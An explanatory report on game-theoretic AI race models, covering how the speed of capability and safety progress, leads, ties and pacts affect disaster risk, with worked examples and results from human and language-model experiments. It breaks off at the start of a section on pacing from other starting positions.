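# How the rate of technological progress affects safety in AI race models

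## What an AI race model contains and what "rate of progress" means in it

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which two or more developers of artificial intelligence gain from being ahead and share the risk of a disaster. Economists and AI researchers use these models to work out when competition leads developers to take more risk than any of them wants, and when self-interest is enough to restrain them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter supporting the development of tools for such a slowdown, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Whether developers will slow down depends partly on how fast the technology can advance and how fast safety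 can follow, both of which most of these models treat as given.

### The parts of the game

The players, called developers here, are usually companies, though much the same mathematics can describe rival states. Each developer has a capability, a single number for how advanced its technology is. This is crude, since real developers are ahead in some things and behind in others, but it makes the idea of a race precise. Each developer chooses how fast its capability rises, from zero (a pause) up to some top speed. The frontier is the capability of the most advanced developer. Two developers with equal capability are tied; otherwise, the gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's. If one developer has a capability of 10 and its rival has 7, the frontier is 10 and the gap is 3.

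Payoffs give the players a reason to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm earns a flow of profit equal to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, which they use in their illustrations, a firm that advances alone by a tenth of a unit raises its profit by about 22 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. If both advance by that much, both profits rise by about 11 percent (own calculation). Each firm therefore gains when both advance, but gains more when it advances alone. In other models, players compete for a prize at a finish line. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), three labs are trying to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and a lab that succeeds earlier has better odds of winning the commercial prize.

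Players also discount the future, which means they value a profit now above the same profit later. With a discount rate r, a profit that arrives after time t has weight e^(−rt). Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, so a profit eighteen months away has about 96 percent of the weight of the same profit today.

AI race models also include a disaster that harms everyone, whoever caused it. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, it permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger in that game depends on how far the frontier is above a safety threshold, the capability level that current safety knowledge and institutions can handle without disaster risk. A follower who catches up with the leader adds no danger, because the frontier has not moved. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab adds its own hazard, and a catastrophe at any one lab destroys every lab's stake.

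In these payoffs, a firm counts a disaster only as the loss of its own future profits and ignores harm to the rest of the world. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the wider losses into account.

### Hazard rates, and where they come from

The models measure danger by a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a disaster in that period is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and 1 − e^(−0.12) is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no disaster has happened in an earlier month.

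The cumulative hazard and the probability of catastrophe are nearly equal when risk is low, but they diverge when risk is high. Gan's baseline scenario has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, an illustrative input that he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers the probability only to 50 percent, and doubling it raises the probability to about 94 percent (own calculation). When comparing two speeds of progress, it therefore matters whether a "halved risk" refers to the hazard or to the probability.

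Hazard acts like extra discounting for a developer, which collects a future profit only if it survives, so the profit's full weight is e^(−rt − H). Unlike ordinary discounting, hazard can be reduced by slowing down, by an amount that depends on the source of the danger. State risk builds up with time spent at a dangerous capability level, so a pause does not end it until safety catches up. Transition risk builds up with each new step of capability, so a pause ends it at once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has state risk. Its companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), puts all the danger in developing the technology and none in having it, and each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Gan includes both kinds of risk.

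Economists used hazard rates to describe the chance of a discovery in race models long before anyone applied them to AI. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, studied firms competing for a single invention. Each firm chooses its research effort once, that effort fixes its hazard rate of success, and the first to succeed wins the whole prize. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains that with more firms, each does less research but the total rises. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, pointed out that this is hardly a race, because no firm can pull ahead. They let firms accumulate experience and found that where only one firm can profitably stay in, a tiny head start can drive the other out unless it can leapfrog the leader. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found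 that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both make more effort as the gap narrows. *Racing with uncertainty*, a later patent race experiment, found only limited support for this theory, since leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind. The loser of a patent race loses the prize and whatever it spent on research. AI race models keep the rivalry and add a possible disaster that harms everyone, including the winner.

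Adding a shared disaster to a race model does not necessarily make the players careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which nearly all the gain goes to whoever moves first. A catastrophe harms every player equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with being second. Players may then deploy a technology even though they expect a net loss from it, and greater catastrophic risk widens the range of conditions in which they do. The harm cancels out only if a disaster hurts a player as much when it holds back as when it moves first. In Fudenberg and Koh's games, a leader that slows down also slows the frontier, which reduces the danger to itself, at least until its rival catches up. Whether slowing was worthwhile depends on what the rival does then.

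### Equilibrium, and why there can be more than one

Because each player's best choice depends on the other's, modellers look for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare separately. A shared deer is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who goes for the deer alone gets nothing. Each hunter does best by making the same choice as the other, so both hunting the deer and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria. Both hunters prefer the deer, but if both are hunting hares, neither can get it by switching alone.

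Nash equilibrium is too loose a condition for a race, which unfolds over time, because it lets players rely on empty threats. Suppose a leader announces that it will race into certain disaster if its rival catches up. A rival who believes this stays behind, so the leader never has to act on the threat. But if the rival did catch up, the leader would not want to destroy its own profits. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories the players don't expect.

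A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium with the added restriction that choices depend only on those parts of the past that still affect payoffs (Maskin and Tirole, 2001, *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*). In an AI race, these are usually each developer's current capability and the height of the safety threshold. Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction partly because it often eliminates many equilibria, which makes a model's predictions sharper, and partly because it describes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality.

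A pact such as "we both go slowly, and if either of us ever breaks away we race for good" requires players to remember who broke away. Markov strategies don't allow this, except through whatever trace the breach has left in the players' capabilities. Maskin and Tirole themselves report a related objection by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a bargainer's fixed strategy is to ask for half, but the bargainer in fact asks for 60 percent seventeen times in a row. The other side must still believe that the next demand will be for half, whereas real rivals learn from each other's conduct. Every Markov perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect, but many subgame perfect equilibria are not Markov, so allowing strategies to depend on history can only add outcomes, some of them safer and some perhaps more dangerous.

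AI development can have the same structure as the deer hunt. Racing means developing at top speed whatever the risk, and pacing means holding the frontier at the safety threshold as the threshold rises. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger both can be equilibria of the same game. If racing carries the 1 percent monthly hazard from the earlier example and pacing carries none (both numbers are invented), the lowest disaster probability over a year in any equilibrium is zero and the highest is about 11 percent. This gap comes entirely from what the developers expect of each other, since the technology and the developers are the same in both cases.

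The lower of these figures, the minimum disaster risk, is the lowest disaster probability among the equilibria considered, for a given starting position and time span. It measures how safe self-interested developers could be with nobody to enforce an agreement. It is not a forecast, because something has to lead all the players to expect the same equilibrium, perhaps earlier talks or shared experience, and the equations seldom include it.

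The minimum and maximum can also move separately. If a change in technology makes pacing unsustainable in the example above, the minimum jumps from zero to 11 percent while the maximum stays the same. A change that rules out racing lowers the maximum to zero without affecting the minimum. A claim that faster progress makes a race "safer" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which figure falls. When the whole set of equilibria is hard to find, authors derive bounds on it instead. In *Racing to Ruin*, for example, the frontier in every subgame perfect equilibrium goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival had already stopped.

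### Three things called the rate of progress

People who ask whether AI is moving too fast may mean any of three quantities. The top development speed, m, is the fastest rate at which a developer can raise its capability. The safety speed, g, is the rate at which the safety threshold rises, in the same units. The third quantity is the ratio m/g. The speed a developer actually chooses, anywhere from zero to m, is a separate quantity that the model has to explain.

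The following example, calculated for this report with invented numbers, shows why the three need separate names. Two developers start at capability 0, which is also the safety threshold, and race to capability 4.

| Case | m and g, in units a year | Time to reach capability 4 | Threshold by then | Frontier above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 and 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| Both speeds doubled | 4 and 2 | 1 year | 2 | 2 |
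| Only top speed doubled | 4 and 1 | 1 year | 1 | 3 |

If both speeds double, the frontier is as far above the threshold at each capability level as before, but developers pass through each level in half the time. If only the top speed doubles, developers go further beyond what safety can handle. AI tools that speed up safety research as much as everything else would be close to the middle row. A large increase in chips, all used to train stronger models, would be closer to the bottom row.

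Papers often choose units in which one of the speeds equals 1. Fudenberg and Koh set the top speed to 1 and let g lie between 0 and 1, so their g is already a ratio, the inverse of m/g. A value of 0.5 means that safety advances half as fast as capability can. The absolute speed then determines the model's unit of time, which is how long a developer needs to gain one unit of capability at top speed. Suppose that m is one unit a year, the discount rate is 4 percent a year and the hazard rate at some distance above the threshold is 2 percent a year. If m and g both double, the unit of time shrinks from a year to six months, and the same discount and hazard rates become 2 percent and 1 percent per unit of time (own calculation). Since the ratio is unchanged, the faster world is equivalent to a slower one with more patient developers and a less hazardous technology. Varying g alone, with m set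 to 1, therefore cannot show what happens when capability and safety both speed up.

Constant speeds are a simplification. In Gan's scenario, AI helps with AI research, so progress accelerates. At full speed, the labs take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about 3 months to cover the second. Safety progress also works differently in his scenario. A growing stock of safety knowledge lowers the hazard at every later capability level, but there is no threshold below which the risk is zero. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

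## How a lead, a tie and the distance to the finish change safety in earlier models

Most earlier models of AI races have no variable for the rate of progress. They focus on how far apart the developers are, what each knows about the other, and how near the finish is. Their results differ on whether a tie is more dangerous than a gap, mainly because their assumptions about the follower differ. In some models a follower can only threaten to overtake, while in others it can cause a disaster while still behind.

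### A lead that pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. All teams choose a safety level once, at the same time, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner's AI is used.

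A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − E if a rival's AI works, where E is the enmity between the teams. At E = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at E = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the outcome depends on the capability gap between the top two. If the leader chooses safety level x, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below x − gap, so overtaking is worth slightly less than x − gap to the follower. Staying behind is worth x(1 − E), since the leader's AI works with probability x. The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as x is at most gap/E, so the leader chooses gap/E, up to a maximum of 1.

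With an enmity of 0.5, a near-tie with a gap of 0.05 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of disaster. A wide gap of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 percent chance of disaster, and with a gap of 0.5 or more there is no risk (own calculation). In an exact tie, disaster is certain. The leader wins in all these cases, but a close follower forces it to give up most of its precautions to stay ahead.

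If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth E times the safety level. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of μ/(nE). The table gives the rule for each case and the resulting risk for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

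| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk, E = 1 and μ = 2 | Disaster risk, E = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(nE) | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | own capability/(nE − E + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| All capabilities | gap/E | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in both columns when teams know nothing about capabilities, but the order of the other two cases changes. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. Such a team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the danger arises when the top two teams have similar capabilities, which happens more often. Adding teams makes this even more common. With E = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk with public capabilities from 42 to 67 percent (own calculation).

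The model does not represent time. Each team chooses once, nobody can wait for a rival to catch up or for safety research to mature, and no quantity stands for faster progress. A high μ means that capability counts for more than skimping on precautions in deciding who wins. Armstrong and colleagues treat μ as a property of the technology, and it should not be read as the rate of progress.

### What rivals learn about the gap

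In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by L wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−dL)), where d is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when d is 1, 73 percent when d is 10 and 99 percent when d is 50 (own calculation). As d grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues'.

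More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a given cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Whether revealing capabilities improves safety also depends on decisiveness. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions. In less decisive races, where luck matters a great deal, even close rivals gain little from cutting precautions, so the first effect is larger and public capabilities are safer than private ones. In the main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities become more dangerous than private ones when decisiveness exceeds about 6.

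Their historical cases show both effects, although they chose the cases to illustrate the model, not to test it. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They argue that the build-up might not have happened if the true gap had been public. The space race shows the opposite effect. Sputnik's public launch in October 1957 revealed a close rival, and the United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own satellite four months later.

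Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also believe that the race is decisive. If they are right, expecting fast progress raises the risk even before the progress arrives. This is only a conjecture, and nothing in their equations connects decisiveness with speed. In 1939–40, when physicists were still publishing their results on fission, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb and was spending far more to build one.

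### When the follower gambles

A follower that loses does no harm in these two models, at least in their basic versions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption, and a tie can then be safer than a lead.

The model has two rival states, each with a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α. A state can wait, or it can deploy a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge is riskier than deploying one level below. In one illustration, deploying the level 1 version has an 11 percent chance of disaster if the state's knowledge is at level 1, but only a 1 percent chance if it is at level 2. The level 3 version is perfectly safe and wins outright. Both states lose 1 if there is a disaster, and a state loses E if its rival wins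 the race, where E is again the enmity and is below 1.

The authors compare the minimum disaster risk when both states are at level 2 with the minimum when one is at level 2 and the other at level 1. They consider only Markov perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy and do not randomise. Let p be the chance that one attempt with the level 1 version ends the race, by victory or disaster. The result depends on E × p:

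- If E × p is at most twice the risk of a cautious deployment, both states can wait for level 3 in equilibrium, and there is no risk from either position.
- Above that, up to a second threshold, the follower waits but tied states deploy cautiously. The tie is riskier.
- Beyond the second threshold the follower deploys at the limit of its knowledge. The gap is riskier.

The first threshold comes from comparing waiting with a cautious attempt. A tied state that waits has even odds of winning, so it expects to lose half the enmity, E/2. A cautious attempt removes that expected loss with probability p but adds the disaster risk, so waiting is at least as good when p × E/2 is no larger than that risk. If the disaster risk is 1 percent and p is 14 percent, tied states can wait only if E is below about 0.14 (own calculation).

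A hostile follower with a workable technology gambles because it gains little by waiting for the leader to finish. This can push the leader into a riskier deployment, since winning at once prevents the follower from causing a disaster later. If the follower catches up, it can get the same performance at a much lower risk, and the danger falls. A follower whose technology hardly works does not gamble, however hostile it is.

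Whether a tie or a gap is safer therefore depends on how a follower can do damage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower can do damage only by scaring the leader, and a wide gap removes that fear. In Stafford and colleagues' model, either state can win or cause a disaster from any position, so a gap does not make the follower harmless. Which assumption fits AI depends on whether a system behind the frontier could still cause a catastrophe if its developer released it too early.

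This model does have a rate of progress, α. A higher α lets states deploy stronger versions sooner and deploy each version safely sooner, much as if m and g rose together. The paper proves the three-part result for values of α that are low enough or high enough, given suitable deployment risks. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and numerical calculations in the paper suggest that the result also holds for a wide range of other values.

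Safer technology can also raise the minimum disaster risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy at the limit of their knowledge when that carries a disaster risk below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the follower holds back, and above 20 percent, there is one in which tied states deploy only cautiously. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore eliminate the cautious equilibrium. A much larger advance would still help, because the minimum risk is low when deployment is either very safe or very dangerous.

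### A pact that needs the right gap

The leader may be able to make it worthwhile for the follower to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact between two states. Research costs money, sometimes yields a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. One discovery, nobody knows which, will bring transformative AI, which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Under the pact, the follower does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either state breaks the terms, both return to the race they would have run without the pact. Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state of the race and not on past behavior, could not support this threat.

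The gap needed depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact. If they are worth more, the follower keeps researching however far behind it is, and the pact may work only for a middle range of gaps. A follower that is too close would rather try to win, and a leader that is too far ahead has little to fear and keeps its discoveries. In the worked example, the pact works only at a gap of two discoveries. The follower breaks it at a gap of one, and the leader breaks it at three or more.

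Higher stakes can help the two sides agree to a pact. If the penalty for losing in that example falls from 4 to 1 per period, the follower accepts the pact whatever the gap, but the leader always refuses it because it no longer fears a race enough.

The speed of discovery matters more if the leader pays the follower in money than if it shares knowledge. With payments, the gap keeps growing until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. A follower that foresees this leaves the deal before that point, the leader anticipates its departure, and the deal unravels backward from the end. Rapid discoveries make the end of the payments more predictable, so payments become less workable. They do not undermine a knowledge-sharing pact in this way, as long as any single discovery is unlikely to be decisive.

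The basic model assumes that each side immediately sees what the other does. Stafford and Trager find that a pact can survive even when the leader cannot see the follower's research, for example when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very costly. Their real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up pursuing them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They acknowledge studies that found recipients of such help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

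### A near finish and a distant one

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the distance to the finish the central variable. A safe developer needs W rounds to reach a prize B. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast, with s above 1, so it needs W/s rounds. Each round also brings in revenue b, which the developers share in proportion to their speed, and safe developers pay a cost c per round. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, the setback risk. There may also be a chance each round that unsafe play is detected, in which case that developer earns nothing for the round.

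The developers belong to a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Each follows one of three rules: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. One rule "spreads" against another if a single newcomer using it is more likely to take over a population using the other than the reverse.

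When the finish is near, the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than b. Two safe developers share the prize and average B/(2W) each per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner but may lose everything, and average (1 − p)sB/(2W). The pair therefore does better playing safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so unsafe play spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

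When the risk of a setback from unsafe development is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would do better if all were safe, yet unsafe play spreads. Regulation that enforces safety improves the outcome only in this range. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety anyway, and below 33 percent, they would lose more from the delay than they would gain by avoiding setbacks. With more than two teams, the upper limit of the range rises because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins.

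If the finish is far away, B/W is small compared with b, and which behaviour spreads depends on revenue along the way. The conflict can then run the other way. With Han and colleagues' values of b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, and a 50 percent chance each round of catching unsafe play, always-safe developers spread at the expense of unsafe ones whatever the setback risk. But as a group, developers would earn more from unsafe play if the risk were below a third (own calculation). Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this range, for instance by monitoring less.

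With no monitoring, conditionally safe developers spread once the setback risk passes 25 percent, although unsafe play is better for the group up to 50 percent. The 25 percent threshold depends on a questionable detail of the payoff matrix, in which a conditionally safe developer carries no setback risk in the rounds when it copies an unsafe rival. If it did carry that risk, both thresholds would be 50 percent, and conditionally safe developers would spread only when safe play is better for the group (own calculation).

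More importantly, welfare in this model means the developers' average payoff. The authors checked that their main results hold when a setback also hurts the other racers, but they left out harm to everyone else. So the advice to encourage risk-taking does not carry over to a technology whose failures would mostly hurt the public.

W does not appear in either near-finish threshold, so the exact date of the finish doesn't matter, only whether it is near or far. Faster progress could still move a race from far to near. If each round took half as long, it would bring in half the revenue, but the prize would stay the same. Speeding up safe and unsafe development equally would therefore have much the same effect as bringing the finish closer, and would make unsafe play more likely to spread at intermediate setback risks (own inference).

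### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of this game online and analysed the choices of 338 participants. A safe move advanced a player by 1.0 and an unsafe move by 1.5. Each player earned 1 per round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

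The winner, or each tied player, could then lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds the player had played unsafely. These rules punish constant unsafe play much more than an occasional unsafe move. In a nine-round race with the maximum at 90 percent, two players who are always unsafe can expect about 7 each, and two who are always safe get 59 each. A player who makes one unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 (own calculation).

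The experimenters' planned comparison of the 60 and 90 percent conditions showed no difference in how often people played unsafe. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's last move. For a player who was tied and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe (own calculation from the reported coefficients).

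The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafe, but this result is only just statistically significant, and not when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. If the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were further ahead were more likely to play unsafe. All the findings about rivals and position came from analyses not planned in advance, and they do not establish cause.

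In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same two-player race with language models. The table shows how often five of the models played unsafe, from ten races at each risk level. The last row is the prediction of an evolutionary model like Han and colleagues'. That model describes a population of imitators, so it is only a rough benchmark for individual players.

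| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

The three Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no consistent trend. None of the five came close to the sharp drop in unsafe play that the evolutionary model predicts at 90 percent risk. Claude Opus 5, tested separately, did come close, going from unsafe play in nearly every decision at the lowest risk to almost none at the highest. People played unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds across all risk levels, close to GPT-5.4 nano's 54 percent, but they varied far more from person to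 person than copies of the same model did from one another.

It is unclear how far the language models' choices reflect an understanding of the race. In a separate test of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Pham and colleagues found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. In the models they tested for this, changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

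## When two developers slow down together: a race against a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let safety advance on its own, whereas in the previous section's models it comes from the precautions a developer takes or the knowledge it gains. They work out when two firms will hold the frontier back so that safety can keep up, with no treaty or regulator to make them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, warns that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that pressure sometimes makes a joint slowdown impossible, and sometimes lasts only as long as each firm expects the other to race. The results below are from the paper's September 2026 version, but MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists a newer one dated October.

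### The game

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while the safety threshold rises at speed g regardless of what the firms do. Both firms always see the threshold and each other's capability, and they can react immediately.

Let D be the frontier's distance above the threshold. Once D is positive, the hazard rate λ(D) never falls as D grows, and each further unit of distance adds no more hazard than the one before. The hazard rate could be constant, for example, or proportional to D. If the frontier stops advancing, the danger continues until the threshold catches up. Because the hazard depends on the frontier and not on the other firm's position, the firm in front controls it alone.

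Each firm's profit flow is again e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B its rival's, so it grows at the rate α − β when both race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the discount rate r is larger than α − β, because otherwise a race without disasters would have infinite value.

### What pacing and racing are worth

Suppose both firms start on the threshold, at a capability of 0, so that each has a profit flow of 1. If they pace, both capabilities rise at speed g and there is never any hazard. Each firm's profit after time t is e^(g(α − β)t), which has a discounted value of e^(−(r − g(α − β))t). Adding this up over all future dates gives the value of pacing:

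P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β))

The zero means that the firms start at a distance of zero from the threshold. If both race instead, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the frontier moves away from the threshold at speed 1 − g. After time t it is (1 − g)t above the threshold, and the firms have been through a cumulative hazard H(t), the sum of λ((1 − g)s) over every moment s up to t. The value of racing is

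R(0) = ∫ e^(−(r − α + β)t − H(t)) dt

where the integral runs over all future dates. It has no simple formula when the hazard changes along the way, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value:

R(0) = 1/(r − α + β + effective hazard)

The effective hazard is also an average of the hazard rates the firms face during the race, weighted by the discounted profit a firm can expect to collect at each date. High hazards late in the race count for little, because the firm discounts late profits heavily and will probably not survive to collect them.

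The effective hazard measures how much the danger affects a firm's decision, and it can look moderate even when a race will almost certainly end in disaster. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. The hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The actual hazard passes 0.9 after 0.28 units of time and keeps climbing, so the probability of a disaster within one unit of time is about 80 percent (own calculation).

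### Low, intermediate and high danger

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when P(0) is at least R(0). Putting in the two formulas and rearranging turns this into a condition on the hazard:

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both pace. Below this cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm can guarantee itself at least the racing value, R(0), whatever its rival does. If it races from a tie, its rival can't go any faster, so the firm is always at the frontier and the danger is the same as if both raced. Its profit is at least as high as in a joint race, since its rival is at best level with it. If R(0) is greater than P(0), either firm will abandon the pacing path.

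Above the cutoff, pacing can survive because a firm gains nothing by breaking away. Its rival sees the attempt and immediately races too, and because their top speeds are equal, no gap opens. The firm is therefore choosing between both racing and both pacing, and it prefers both pacing. This argument assumes that rivals see each other's progress immediately, and delays weaken it, as a later section explains.

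A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, determines whether constant racing can also be an equilibrium. If a leader on the threshold paces for a while against a rival that always races, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. This is a larger loss than in a joint slowdown, because the rival does not slow down in return, but the leader avoids the hazard while it paces. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, the leader does better by pacing for a while and then racing again, even though its rival narrows the gap. "Always race" is then not a Markov perfect equilibrium, which requires each firm to make its best choice from every position.

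The test has to be made when one firm is ahead. If two firms are tied and only one slows down, the danger is not reduced, because the other keeps advancing the frontier. The harm from a disaster then cancels out of the decision, much as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two tied firms that are each certain the other will always race therefore have no reason to slow down, however high the hazard (own inference). This certainty is unreasonable at high hazards, because a rival that found itself ahead would want to slow down.

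Theorem 1 of the paper combines these arguments. The table applies it to three hazards, using the earlier values of α, β, r and g, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The payoffs are per unit of a firm's starting profit flow (own calculation). The fourth column is for a leader so far ahead that a racing rival never catches up.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Only the leader paces | Equilibria |
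|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

The theorem is slightly weaker than the labels in the last column imply. Below the lower cutoff, it rules out permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold, but not every outcome between pacing and racing. Above the upper cutoff, it rules out the strategy of racing from every position, but does not show that all equilibria are safe. The theorem is still enough for the minimum disaster risk, because two firms tied on the threshold have an equilibrium with no risk whenever the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff.

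A hazard in the top row is low only compared with the profits from growth. If the hazard is 0.3 at any distance above the threshold, a race lasting five units of time has a 78 percent probability of disaster (own calculation). The firms race anyway because the growth is worth more to them than the profits they expect to lose.

Racing and pacing are both equilibria over a range of width (1 − g)β. This range exists only because a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits. If β were zero, a firm would give up the same growth whether it slowed down alone or with its rival, and the two cutoffs would be equal (own inference).

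In this middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396. Racing from the start gives it 0.3448, so it doesn't slow down. If the rival would instead pace after catching up, the leader's payoff from slowing down rises to 0.370 (own calculation). Only the rival's expected behaviour differs between the two cases, so a credible public statement of intent could make a difference here that it could not make at a hazard of 0.3. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which is that the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination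 may be needed.

### Pacing from other starting positions

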